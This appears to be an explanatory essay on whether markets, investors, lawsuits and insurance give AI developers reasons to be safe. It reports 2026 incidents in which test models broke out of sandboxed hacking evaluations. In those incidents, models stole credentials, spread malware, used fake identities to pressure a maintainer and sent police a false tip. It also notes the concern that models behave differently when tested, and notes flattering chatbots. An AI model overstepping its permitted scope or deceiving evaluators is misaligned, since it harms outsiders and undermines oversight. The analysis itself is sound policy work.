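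Narayanan and Kapoor use social media as their counterexample. Companies competed to build more absorbing recommendation algorithms, and market forces arguably failed to align their revenue with the good of society. After a car crash, people can usually tell whether the product failed, and the company's reputation suffers at once, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transportation and others to resemble social media.

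They also recognize that a large enough company might do catastrophic damage before going bankrupt, which would make its bankruptcy little consolation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from May 2026, they don't rely on customers to address deliberate misuse. They argue that society should strengthen its defenses, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do and screening orders for synthetic DNA. So even prominent optimists rely on the market mainly to prevent accidents.

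### When businesses buy the model

Many people use frontier AI through another company's product. A travel agency might build its booking assistant on a model from a large AI developer. If the assistant gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers first. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models this situation with one provider and several competing client firms. They act in four steps:

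1. The provider decides how much to spend on making its model safer.
2. Each client negotiates its own fee with the provider.
3. Each client decides how much extra safety training to pay for.
4. The clients compete to sell their products.

A client's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b / (k + n<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>β</sup>

The term a is the cost with a perfectly trained model. The fraction is the extra cost of accidents, such as fines and lost reputation. It shrinks as the client adds more safety data, k, or the provider adds more, n. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less useful for booking trips than the agency's own. A higher β means accident costs fall faster as data is added.

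If each data point costs a client λ, and A is how much the client's profit falls when its unit cost rises by one, the client adds data until the total reaches

k + n<sup>ρ</sup> = (βbA/λ)<sup>1/(1+β)</sup>

When β = 1, this is √(bA/λ), the same square-root rule as in the earlier example of a firm choosing its accident risk. If the provider has already done at least this much, the client adds nothing.

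Tsoy finds that clients invest more in safety than would maximize the whole industry's profit. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from its rivals. Each agency counts those customers as a gain, but for the industry, the rivals' loss partly cancels that gain. Trout reports the same pattern in older research on product liability, where firms selling close substitutes take business from one another by making their products safer.

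The size of the effect depends on how similar the products are. Tsoy measures this with γ, which runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. For five clients and β = 1, his formulas give:

| Similarity of products (γ) | Safety training compared with the level that maximizes industry profit | Compared with the level that maximizes market welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% more | 13% less |
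| 0.5 | 53% more | 3% less |
| 0.8 | 91% more | 9% more |

Market welfare here is the companies' profits plus what consumers gain from the products. It leaves out the direct harm accidents do to consumers, so the 9% in the last row doesn't mean those clients are too careful.

Adding competitors doesn't necessarily increase safety either. Each client sells less when it has more rivals, so it has fewer sales over which to recover the cost of safety training. With γ at 0.5, each client aims for about a third less safety training when there are ten clients than when there are two.

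In Tsoy's main model, the provider pays nothing when an accident happens, so it gains from safety only because clients will pay more for a safer model. Suppose (with invented numbers) that better training would cost the provider $30 million and be worth $10 million to each of five clients. The total benefit of $50 million exceeds the cost, so the training should go ahead. But if the provider can raise its fees by only half of that benefit, it collects an extra $25 million and loses $5 million on the training.

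The clients would be better off if they jointly paid the difference, but each negotiates alone, after the provider has decided what to spend. The provider's incentive grows with the number of clients, since one round of training helps them all. It is also stronger when clients pay a flat subscription than when they pay for each token, the small unit of text that developers often charge for. A fee per token discourages clients from using the model, which leaves less profit to share.

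The model excludes catastrophic risk by design. It covers modest, frequent errors that become steadily rarer with more training data, and it assumes that a lack of safety data isn't very costly to a client. A travel agency can weigh the cost of bad legal advice against the price of preventing it, but it has little reason to pay to prevent a cyberattack on strangers by another user of the same AI model. The result that clients invest heavily in safety therefore applies to accidents whose costs they bear.

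### Did customers leave after incidents?

The clearest test is whether people stopped using AI products after something went wrong. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in July 2025 and later produced sexualized images of real people without their consent. Families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, alleging that chatbots contributed to suicides. Activists have called for boycotts of OpenAI. But nobody seems to have published a careful estimate of how many customers left because of any of these episodes, comparable to the studies of airline traffic after crashes.

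Total usage shows only that too few users left to stop growth. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Tech.eu, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion for the whole company in September 2026. At that average growth of roughly 8 million users a week, even a substantial boycott of 5 million people would hardly be visible in the total, because new users could replace them in less than a week.

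The Grok images also show why customers may not object to a harmful product. The people who asked for the images got what they wanted, and the harm fell on those depicted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this kind of imagery as a typical market failure, because the cost of developing the product doesn't include the harm to its victims.

Revenue is only slightly more informative. Between late July and early September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's revenue for July to September was $17 billion, about 47% more than in the previous quarter. In that previous quarter, revenue had grown about 144%.

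Revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47% a quarter, which is weak evidence either for or against market discipline. The percentages imply that revenue rose from about $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion and then to $17 billion. No company can keep growing by 144% a quarter for long, so growth would probably have slowed anyway. Anthropic mainly blamed its operating loss that quarter on expensive short-term computing contracts, which suggests that it was struggling to serve the demand it had.

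The timing makes the effect even harder to see. The first disclosure came a month into the quarter, and businesses with contracts can't always leave at once. The disclosures could also have slowed growth by deterring new customers. A good test would compare renewals and new contracts at Anthropic with those at its rivals before and after the disclosures, but AI companies mostly don't publish these numbers.

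Polls suggest that the public is worried enough to punish AI companies, but very large numbers of people use their products. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll that Our World in Data cites, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. An AP-NORC poll published in October found that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, and PPC Land reported that Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users that autumn.

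The polls surveyed Americans, while the users live around the world, so the two groups only partly overlap. But what people tell pollsters doesn't reliably predict what they buy. For example, passengers kept flying with United Airlines after a man was dragged off one of its planes in 2017.

Worried customers also have a good reason to keep using AI. Passengers who avoid a dangerous airline make themselves safer, but someone who cancels a subscription because they think AI could threaten human survival loses a useful tool and faces almost the same danger as before. Everyone shares the benefit of a boycott, while only the boycotters bear the inconvenience. Even universal concern about catastrophic risk might therefore have little effect on sales.

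### What investors react to

Investors react when AI products fail. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the companies lost market value. Share prices fell more at smaller companies than at larger ones, and more after recent failures than after earlier ones. Inaccurate results cost investors the most, followed by safety failures, privacy violations and unfairness.

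The product-quality argument predicts roughly this order. A customer notices inaccurate results and may stop paying for them, while unfairness often hurts someone else, such as a rejected job applicant. The difference by size is less encouraging for frontier AI, because an incident with one product may hardly affect the value of a company like Alphabet. Also, many of the companies that use AI services don't develop frontier models, so the results apply more to Tsoy's client firms than to his provider.

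*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found a much larger average short-term abnormal loss of 21% after AI incidents. But it covers only five American firms, so one firm's large loss could account for most of the average. Firms with AI incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow, so they may have been in trouble for other reasons. The rest of the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days, which suggests that investors didn't see the incidents as a problem for the whole industry.

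Companies' reports to investors are a less direct measure. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with reports the companies involved filed before and after them. It checked whether each company had named the relevant type of risk, such as privacy violations or security flaws, even if it never mentioned the incident.

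Before the incidents happened, the companies had disclosed the type of risk for 67% of system failures, where the AI made an error, broke down or was attacked. They had done so for only 2% of broader social harms, such as disinformation or damage to independent news outlets. The gap also exists within individual companies. Alphabet, for example, had disclosed the risk for 66% of its system failures but none of its social harms.

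Companies might name system failures more often because they name more risks of every kind. To check this, the researchers randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year. By chance alone, companies would have disclosed the risk before 54% of system failures and 29% of social harms. The actual figures were 62% and 1%.

A plausible explanation is that companies expect system failures to cost them money and social harms to cost them little. When they disclose a system failure, they usually describe it as a risk to themselves. For 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents in the broader category of AI safety, failures and limitations, the relevant passages name only the company as a victim.

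Risk disclosures are an imperfect measure of what incidents cost a company. A lawyer can add a general warning about AI without anyone expecting a loss, and a huge company can leave out an incident because it is small relative to its revenue. Amazon had previously disclosed the relevant type of risk for only 8 of its 150 incidents. The sample also excludes unlisted companies, including OpenAI, which had more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

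Disclosures have become more common. Companies failed to name the type of risk in 61% of system failures in 2016–2019 but in 19% in 2024–2026. However, just 1% of all the incidents led a company to add specific details of what happened to an existing warning. Some companies did change their products. For example, Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition, and Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute these changes to regulators, courts or the press, not to the disclosures.

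### What a buyer can observe

Customers can reward safety only if they can recognize it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that customers struggle to evaluate an AI model's safety and may care more about its features. It contrasts AI with medicine, where doctors and patients strongly prefer drugs with a proven record and regulators require extensive tests before drugs can be sold. But customers know a lot about some of a model's failures and almost nothing about others.

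They are good at noticing frequent errors. Barak cites a rule from the computer scientist Zico Kolter for when a model that makes mistakes is still worth using. Suppose that doing a task yourself takes time G, checking the model's answer takes time V, and the model is right with probability p. If you always check, and redo the task when the answer is wrong, the expected time is V + (1 − p)G. This is less than G when

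V < pG

If a task takes an hour and a model is right 90% of the time, using the model saves time when checking its answer takes less than 54 minutes. A competitor's model that is right 95% of the time saves the buyer another three minutes per task on average. A business that does thousands of such tasks will notice the difference and pay for the better model.

A rare failure hardly affects how much an AI model is worth to a buyer. If one answer in 10,000 is wrong in a new way, and the buyer loses only the hour needed to redo the task, avoiding that failure is worth about a third of a second per task. Avoiding it is worth more if the failure could delete a database, but only in proportion to the buyer's own loss. If the loss falls on strangers, avoiding the failure may still be worth only a third of a second to the buyer.

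Buyers also can't easily measure how rare a failure is. If a business tests a model on 1,000 tasks and sees no serious failure, it can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, it would need about 3 million tests without a failure. A business that makes 10,000 requests a month has about a 1% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure in a given month.

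An AI developer is in a much better position than its customers to notice rare failures. If it handles a billion requests a day, a failure that occurs once in a million requests happens about 1,000 times a day, though someone still has to recognize it. This information gap is bigger than the one between an airline and its passengers. Passengers can't compare safety records either, but everyone hears about a crash, and the airline doesn't have thousands of crashes that only it knows about to learn from.

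Testing may also mislead buyers. Barak describes a concern that an AI system could learn to tell when it is in training and behave differently after deployment. Then even 3 million clean tests would be weak evidence of how it behaves in use. A client that has tested a model thoroughly may also have to start again when the developer updates it, sometimes without telling the client. An airliner design, by contrast, stays in service for decades, which gives airlines and regulators time to learn its faults.

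### Is it easy to switch?

A passenger buys one flight at a time and can choose another airline for the next one. The main drawbacks are lost frequent-flier points and perhaps a less convenient schedule. A casual chatbot user can switch even more easily by opening a different app.

Regular users have more to lose by switching chatbots, because they may leave behind old conversations, information the chatbot has saved about them and a conversational style they are used to. O'Reilly reports that after users protested over losing the personality of an older GPT-4 model, Narayanan called changes in a model's personality "a whole new switching cost".

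That protest shows that customers can pressure an AI company when they notice a change and dislike it. But the pressure may not favor safety. Some people enjoy a chatbot that flatters them or agrees with everything they believe, and a developer that corrects this behavior for their own good could lose them to a rival.

A business that switches AI models has to rewrite its instructions, connect its software to the new model and repeat its tests. It may also have to redo some of the safety training that, in Tsoy's model, it paid for. An airline that has trained its pilots on one type of aircraft faces a similar obstacle. But changing AI models may take weeks or months, while replacing a fleet may take many years, so a dissatisfied business can leave its supplier more easily than an airline can.

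Only a few companies build frontier models, however, so a safer alternative may be hard to find. A business that wanted to leave Anthropic over the break-ins would have learned from CNN and The Indian Express in August and September 2026 that Meta's and Google's models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

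## Which AI harms cost their maker little or nothing?

Customers can punish an AI company only for harm they notice and care about. Some of the harm AI could do would fall on people who never chose the product. Other harm would be spread too thinly, come too late or be too large for anyone to make the company pay for it.

### The 2019 list

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that AI companies have the same incentives to be careful as other companies, but in a weaker form. All three were at OpenAI, so they were describing their own employer's industry. They gave five reasons:

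- Customers can't easily judge how safe an AI system is.
- Companies and regulators may not be able to judge it either, because neural networks are hard to interpret.
- Much of the harm is likely to fall on third parties.
- Good AI regulation is hard to write, and companies can move abroad to avoid it.
- Progress might come in a sudden jump that puts one company years ahead. That company could profit without needing customers' approval, and courts might be unable to enforce judgments against it.

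The prediction that companies wouldn't understand their own systems has held up well. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during tests, and described this as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. By September, it had concluded that the models were reckless and had tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real. Its tests before release hadn't revealed misbehavior this severe, so the company couldn't properly weigh the danger when it released the models.

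The same incidents support the prediction about third parties. Customers' ignorance is still a problem for rare failures, but much less of one for everyday mistakes.

The point about regulation is partly out of date. Hardly any rules were aimed at AI in 2019, but California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026. The law still has large gaps. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, developers must report a safety incident to the state only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm.

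The sudden jump hasn't happened. Models from four companies broke into outside systems in tests that became public within a few months of each other, which suggests that no company is years ahead. But Askell and colleagues add that fast, steady progress could also outpace the law, and the evidence for this is stronger. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic was still warning in September 2026 that liability for autonomous AI was an open legal question.

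### Harm to outsiders

AI developers test how well a model can hack by asking it, for example, to find secret information on a simulated network. They often switch off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks to find out what the model can do. In 2026 it emerged that several models had gone beyond the simulation and attacked real organizations.

OpenAI's case came to light when the victim, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on July 16 that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. KQED reports that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI's models had apparently been searching for the answers to their test.

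OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models entered the systems of three organizations. At one company, a model took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. In another incident, a model published malicious software that ran on the computers of several outsiders, including a security company. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

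In August, while preparing records for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. The incident dated from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to its September assessment. But in October it disclosed further incidents, many involving government websites. In one, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops*.

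The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar incident. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking test in July 2026. In ten of them, AI agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's security team had noticed unusual traffic, and the institute stopped the tests within about an hour. In October, AISI published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 had attacked the project.

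In similar cases, a Meta model hacked one company, according to CNN, and Google's Gemini hacked three companies, according to The Indian Express.

The known direct costs to the companies are small, and nobody has shown that customers left. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests, searched its records, gave METR access for an investigation and added monitoring. In its July account, Anthropic said it was working with the affected organizations to fix the problems but didn't mention compensation.

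The incidents have led to lawsuits, but not from the companies the models broke into. In September a public-interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and accused it of "externalizing the harms" of unsafe decisions (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). In November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*).

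Both suits ask for court orders instead of damages. An order that forced a company to change how it develops models could cost far more than compensating a few victims, so it's too early to say that the incidents cost little. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calls such behavior "a real investment risk" that grows as AI agents gain more autonomy. Investors knew about the incidents when Anthropic went public on November 19, and the company still ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. The risk may still have lowered that valuation, but nobody knows what investors would have paid without it.

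Harm often doesn't reduce the AI company's profit because the victim doesn't notice it. For example, suppose an intrusion does $1 million of harm, one victim in three notices, and half of those who notice can trace it to the AI company. Even if courts always awarded full damages, the company should expect to pay only a sixth of the harm, or about $167,000.

A victim who traces the attack still has to win in court. The most likely claim is negligence, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, so the victim would have to show that the company failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. Showing this may get easier as incidents become more common. The federal hacking law, by contrast, requires intent.

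A company that cared only about profit would therefore have a reason not to search its old tests. Anthropic searched and disclosed what it found, which brought more scrutiny. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had withheld logs and failed to fully answer most of his questions. A company that never looked would have had no incidents to explain, unless a victim or an outside tester found them. Hugging Face showed that this can happen, and the possibility puts some pressure on companies to come forward.

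The closest counterpart in aviation is a crash that hits people on the ground. British law has made an aircraft's owner strictly liable for physical damage on the ground since 1920, so victims there don't have to prove carelessness. A crashed airliner is also hard to overlook and easy to trace, so victims don't need the airline to search its records to learn who harmed them.

### Diffuse harm

Some harms are large in total but small for each victim. Askell and colleagues give the example of people losing trust in online sources. A customer might use a model to write thousands of fake product reviews. He gets what he paid for and the AI company earns its fee, but shoppers waste time and money and gradually stop trusting honest reviews too.

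If fake material cost 100 million people $5 each, the total would be $500 million, but nobody would hire a lawyer over $5. A class action can combine small claims, but shoppers still can't tell which company's model wrote a review, or whether a person did. They also can't easily show how much of their distrust is due to AI, since people distrusted online reviews long before chatbots. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies rarely warn investors about this kind of harm, which suggests they expect it to cost them little.

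Governments or companies could use facial recognition to invade people's privacy or suppress political speech. A developer may want to build safeguards against this, but the safeguards can cost more than they earn if nobody holds the developer responsible for misuse. Askell and colleagues note that Microsoft asked for regulation requiring companies to invest in such safeguards. American airlines likewise asked for federal safety rules in the 1920s.

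Aircraft noise is the nearest aviation counterpart to AI harms that cost their maker little. Passengers choose an airline for its fares and schedule, not for how little noise it makes for people under the flight path. The British law of 1920 that protected people from falling aircraft also barred them from suing over the noise of ordinary flights. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1962 that the county that owned the Pittsburgh airport, not the airlines, had to compensate a nearby homeowner.

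Regulation did more than lawsuits to make aircraft quieter. In 1968 Congress gave the FAA the power to limit aircraft noise, and a 1990 law required airlines to retire or modify their loudest large jets by the end of 1999. Airlines also had their own reason to buy newer, quieter engines, which burned less fuel.

Aircraft noise was an easier problem than loss of trust in information, because anyone can measure noise with a microphone at the end of a runway. A regulator could set a decibel limit and test each type of aircraft before airlines bought it. Nobody has a comparable way to measure how much one AI model reduces people's trust in what they read.

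### Delayed harm

A company may sell a frontier model for only a year or two before replacing it, while some of the model's effects take much longer to appear. Code the model wrote may contain a flaw that nobody exploits for years. Nobody can know yet how a childhood spent talking to chatbots affects people as adults.

Suppose a model does $1 billion of harm that comes to light in eight years. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the company would value that liability at about $467 million today. If the company also has a 5% chance of failing each year, the figure falls to about $310 million, even if it would compensate victims in full if it survived. The executives who approved the model may have left by then and sold their shares.

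The January incident at Anthropic is a mild example of delay. Anthropic didn't discover it until August, and in its September assessment it described the model involved, Claude Opus 4.6, as an older one. Customers who chose Opus 4.6 in the meantime couldn't have taken the incident into account.

Companies have some reason to care about later harm. Investors value AI companies largely for profits they expect years from now, and a scandal in five years could destroy those profits. A company can also fix a model for every user at once if the model runs on the company's own servers. But it can't recall flawed code that customers have already installed, or undo harm already done to a child. Askell and colleagues point out that future generations can't penalize today's companies.

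Aviation's counterpart to these AI harms is carbon dioxide, because a flight's emissions keep warming the climate long after the airline has collected the fare. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 left emissions from international flights to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. ICAO's member countries took until 2016 to agree on a scheme that requires airlines to buy offsets, and only for emissions above a baseline. The European Union has made airlines pay for emissions from flights within Europe since 2012, though it gave them many of the permits for free.

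Fuel is expensive, so airlines have always had a reason to burn less of it. Emissions per passenger have fallen a great deal since the 1970s, but total emissions have risen because people fly much more. The market encouraged efficiency but didn't make airlines pay for the damage done by their remaining emissions.

### Catastrophe

The worst harms could destroy the institutions that would make a company pay. If an AI system killed everyone, no customer could leave and no court could award damages. A lesser disaster could still bankrupt the company and exhaust its insurers' funds. Anthropic warned in a November 2026 stock-market filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Irreplaceable Education Fund notes in its complaint.

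Askell and colleagues expect companies to give too little weight to catastrophes if the most they can lose is what they are able to pay. A company seeking profit then has little reason to limit the damage. For example, a company worth $1 trillion might risk an accident that would do $200 trillion of harm. A precaution that reduced the harm to $2 trillion would save the world $198 trillion, but it wouldn't benefit the company's owners financially, because they would lose everything in either case. They would still benefit from making the accident less likely.

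September 11 is the nearest counterpart in aviation. The government covered much of the harm that the airlines couldn't pay for, which required a working government with money to spend. No aviation accident has threatened society as a whole. The deadliest accident, a collision between two Boeing 747s in Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people, and survivors and investigators could help others learn from it.

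Pressure to prevent a catastrophe that nobody would survive has to come beforehand, from people who expect it. Near misses can help, and the 2026 incidents did attract lawsuits and attention from Congress. But this pressure depends on people agreeing about a danger they haven't experienced.

### Don't the makers share the risk?

Pilots are careful partly because they would die in a crash too. The people who build AI have a similar reason to be careful, since they live in the world they endanger, and many AI leaders take the danger seriously. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and in 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25% (both quoted by Irreplaceable Education Fund). Both men kept building AI, so fear for their own lives evidently wasn't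 enough to stop them.

Someone who shares a risk with everyone else bears only a small part of the expected harm. Suppose a founder can gain $100 million by releasing a model early, which adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance that everyone dies. A purely selfish founder would have reason to refuse only if they valued their own life at more than $100 billion. The expected loss is about 8 million lives, of which the founder's own share is a thousandth of one life.

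Most precautions require little sacrifice from a pilot. A pilot who delays a flight to have an engine checked usually loses only some time. An AI founder who takes precautions may have to give up a great deal of money and influence, so the same concern for personal survival leads to less caution.

Even a little concern for other people could make up the difference. The founder in the example gains $12.50 for each expected death, so anyone who would pay more than that to save a stranger's life should refuse. Askell and colleagues treat the assumption that companies are driven purely by profit as a worst case. They don't find it plausible, and they worry that it could be self-fulfilling. They think other motives will generally favor responsible development and rarely work against it.

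That last claim seems too optimistic. People can have unselfish reasons to hurry or compete, since they may expect AI to cure diseases or think a careless rival would otherwise get there first. Founders can also be wrong about the risk. Trout points to overconfidence in the young AI industry and to the winner's curse. If several equally well-informed people estimate how dangerous a project is, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to go ahead, and that estimate is probably too low.

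Good motives have still made some difference. Profit alone doesn't easily explain Anthropic's search for incidents that the victims hadn't noticed, although the company may also have wanted to protect its reputation for safety. Employees can also object. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. But quitting also removes a worried person from the company's decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable way to work together" on pacing the release of powerful models, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company continued to develop new models in the meantime.

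## Can lawsuits and insurance make AI companies pay for a catastrophe?

If victims can sue a company and make it pay, it has a reason to be careful even if its founders don't care who gets hurt. Airlines face strong pressure of this kind because a dead passenger's family doesn't have to prove that the airline was careless. Someone harmed by an AI model usually has to prove much more, and a big enough disaster could leave the developer owing more than it can pay.

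### What does a victim have to prove?

Under American law, victims can sue in two main ways. In a negligence claim, they must show that the developer owed them a duty of care and harmed them by breaching it. In a product liability claim, they must show that a defective product harmed them, but they often don't have to show that the developer was careless.

Legal duty is hard to establish when a user hurts someone else, because the law rarely requires a company to prevent a stranger's crime. A woman has sued OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

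Even if the developer owed a duty, the victim still has to show what a careful developer would have done. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that American courts consider an industry's customs but can find them unreasonable. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio, although most tugs had none. An AI company can't excuse itself just by showing that its rivals also skip a safety test. But a radio was cheap and obviously useful, whereas experts disagree about which precautions make an AI model safe.

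Product liability partly avoids this question, but courts have usually treated software as a service. It is therefore unclear whether strict product liability applies to language models, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Software companies also disclaim liability in their terms of use. Courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical goods in the 20th century, but software disclaimers have survived, as Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* explains. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's claim against Character.AI proceed, partly on the basis that its chatbot app was a product. The company later settled.

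Causation is harder to prove when a user or another company stands between the model and the victim. An AI provider doesn't fully control how its clients train and deploy its model, which is why Tsoy assumes that only the clients pay for accidents. Contracts also shift losses to clients. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees paid in the previous 12 months, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. If a customer pays $100,000 a year and a faulty AI agent costs it $30 million, it can recover at most $100,000. The large developers protect their customers against copyright claims, but not against claims over deaths, injuries or cyberattacks.

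A liability limit in a developer's contract doesn't bind bystanders, who never signed it. But negligence law generally doesn't compensate people who lose only money. In 2019 the California Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak couldn't recover the income they lost when residents moved away. If an AI agent shut down a payment network for a day, shops that lost sales would probably get nothing from the developer, even though lost business might be most of the harm.

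### Lawsuits over chatbots

Bereaved families have brought most of the early test cases. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him in taking his own life. OpenAI has argued that he misused its product. The parents of Zane Shamblin, another user who died by suicide, made nine legal claims, including negligence, defective design and deliberately encouraging suicide, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

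California has combined many of these suits into one proceeding in San Francisco (Tech Justice Law Project, *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*). In November 2026 the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI would be held legally responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, 2026).

Another case may matter more for bystanders. In 2025 a man in Connecticut killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. The suit over her death was the first to tie a chatbot to a homicide, according to Fortune (2025). Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a related suit. The judge reasoned that whether the model encouraged harm to others was a separate question from whether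 it encouraged self-harm, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He didn't decide whether OpenAI was liable for either death.

Eight state attorneys general also filed coordinated complaints against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and private plaintiffs filed five more around the same time, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

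Nobody has yet won damages for a break-in by an AI model. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs list such break-ins, including one into an Australian government health database, but they are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which doesn't provide damages.

### Will the law change?

Legislators disagree about whether to make AI developers easier to sue. A Senate bill that Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025 would do so by classifying AI systems as products. Some states would rather reduce liability for companies that accept outside checks. Connecticut passed a law in 2026 that lets it license private organizations to verify AI systems from July 2027, and their approval will count as evidence in court. CSIS describes a stronger bill in Ohio, under which courts would presume that a developer wasn't liable for a risk that such an organization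 had checked. A victim could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or deception. The bill was still in committee in August.

California considered making developers more liable for catastrophes but chose transparency rules instead. Its frontier AI law caps penalties at $1 million for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). The maximum penalty is 0.1% of a $1 billion loss, though victims can still sue for damages under ordinary law.

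The European Union is making claims easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the EU market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. Developers are strictly liable for defects that kill or injure people, damage private property or destroy personal files. Both customers and bystanders can claim. Courts can order a company to hand over evidence, and can presume that the product was defective or caused the harm if technical complexity makes proof too difficult.

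This brings European victims closer to the position of an airline passenger, but the directive doesn't cover businesses' lost profits. The law professor Andrea Bertolini, whom CSIS quotes, thinks the directive keeps the flaws of the 1985 version, which produced few successful claims. The EU also withdrew a separate directive on AI liability in 2025.

### A case where liability worked

Liability has already cost one frontier developer a lot of money. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate websites, and in June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training a model on books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies wasn't. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times.

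The authors had few of the usual difficulties. Copyright registrations identified the victims, and records of the downloads showed which books Anthropic had taken. Anthropic, not a user or client firm, had made the copies. The authors didn't have to prove how much they had lost, because American law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 for each work. At the maximum, Anthropic would have owed over $70 billion, so it had a strong reason to settle.

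The settlement was larger than Anthropic's revenue of $1.4 billion for the quarter in which it agreed to pay. A year later, the company took in $1.5 billion about every eight days. Lawsuits that take years are therefore a weaker threat to a fast-growing company, because its revenue can outgrow even a large bill for past conduct. But growth also gives the company more to lose in a much larger disaster.

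### Could an AI company pay $20 billion?

In mid-2025, Trout tested whether AI developers are judgment-proof, or unable to pay what a court could award, by imagining a $20 billion judgment against one. He chose that amount because it is about the most any company can insure. The largest single policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, cover a few billion dollars, and some companies combine several policies.

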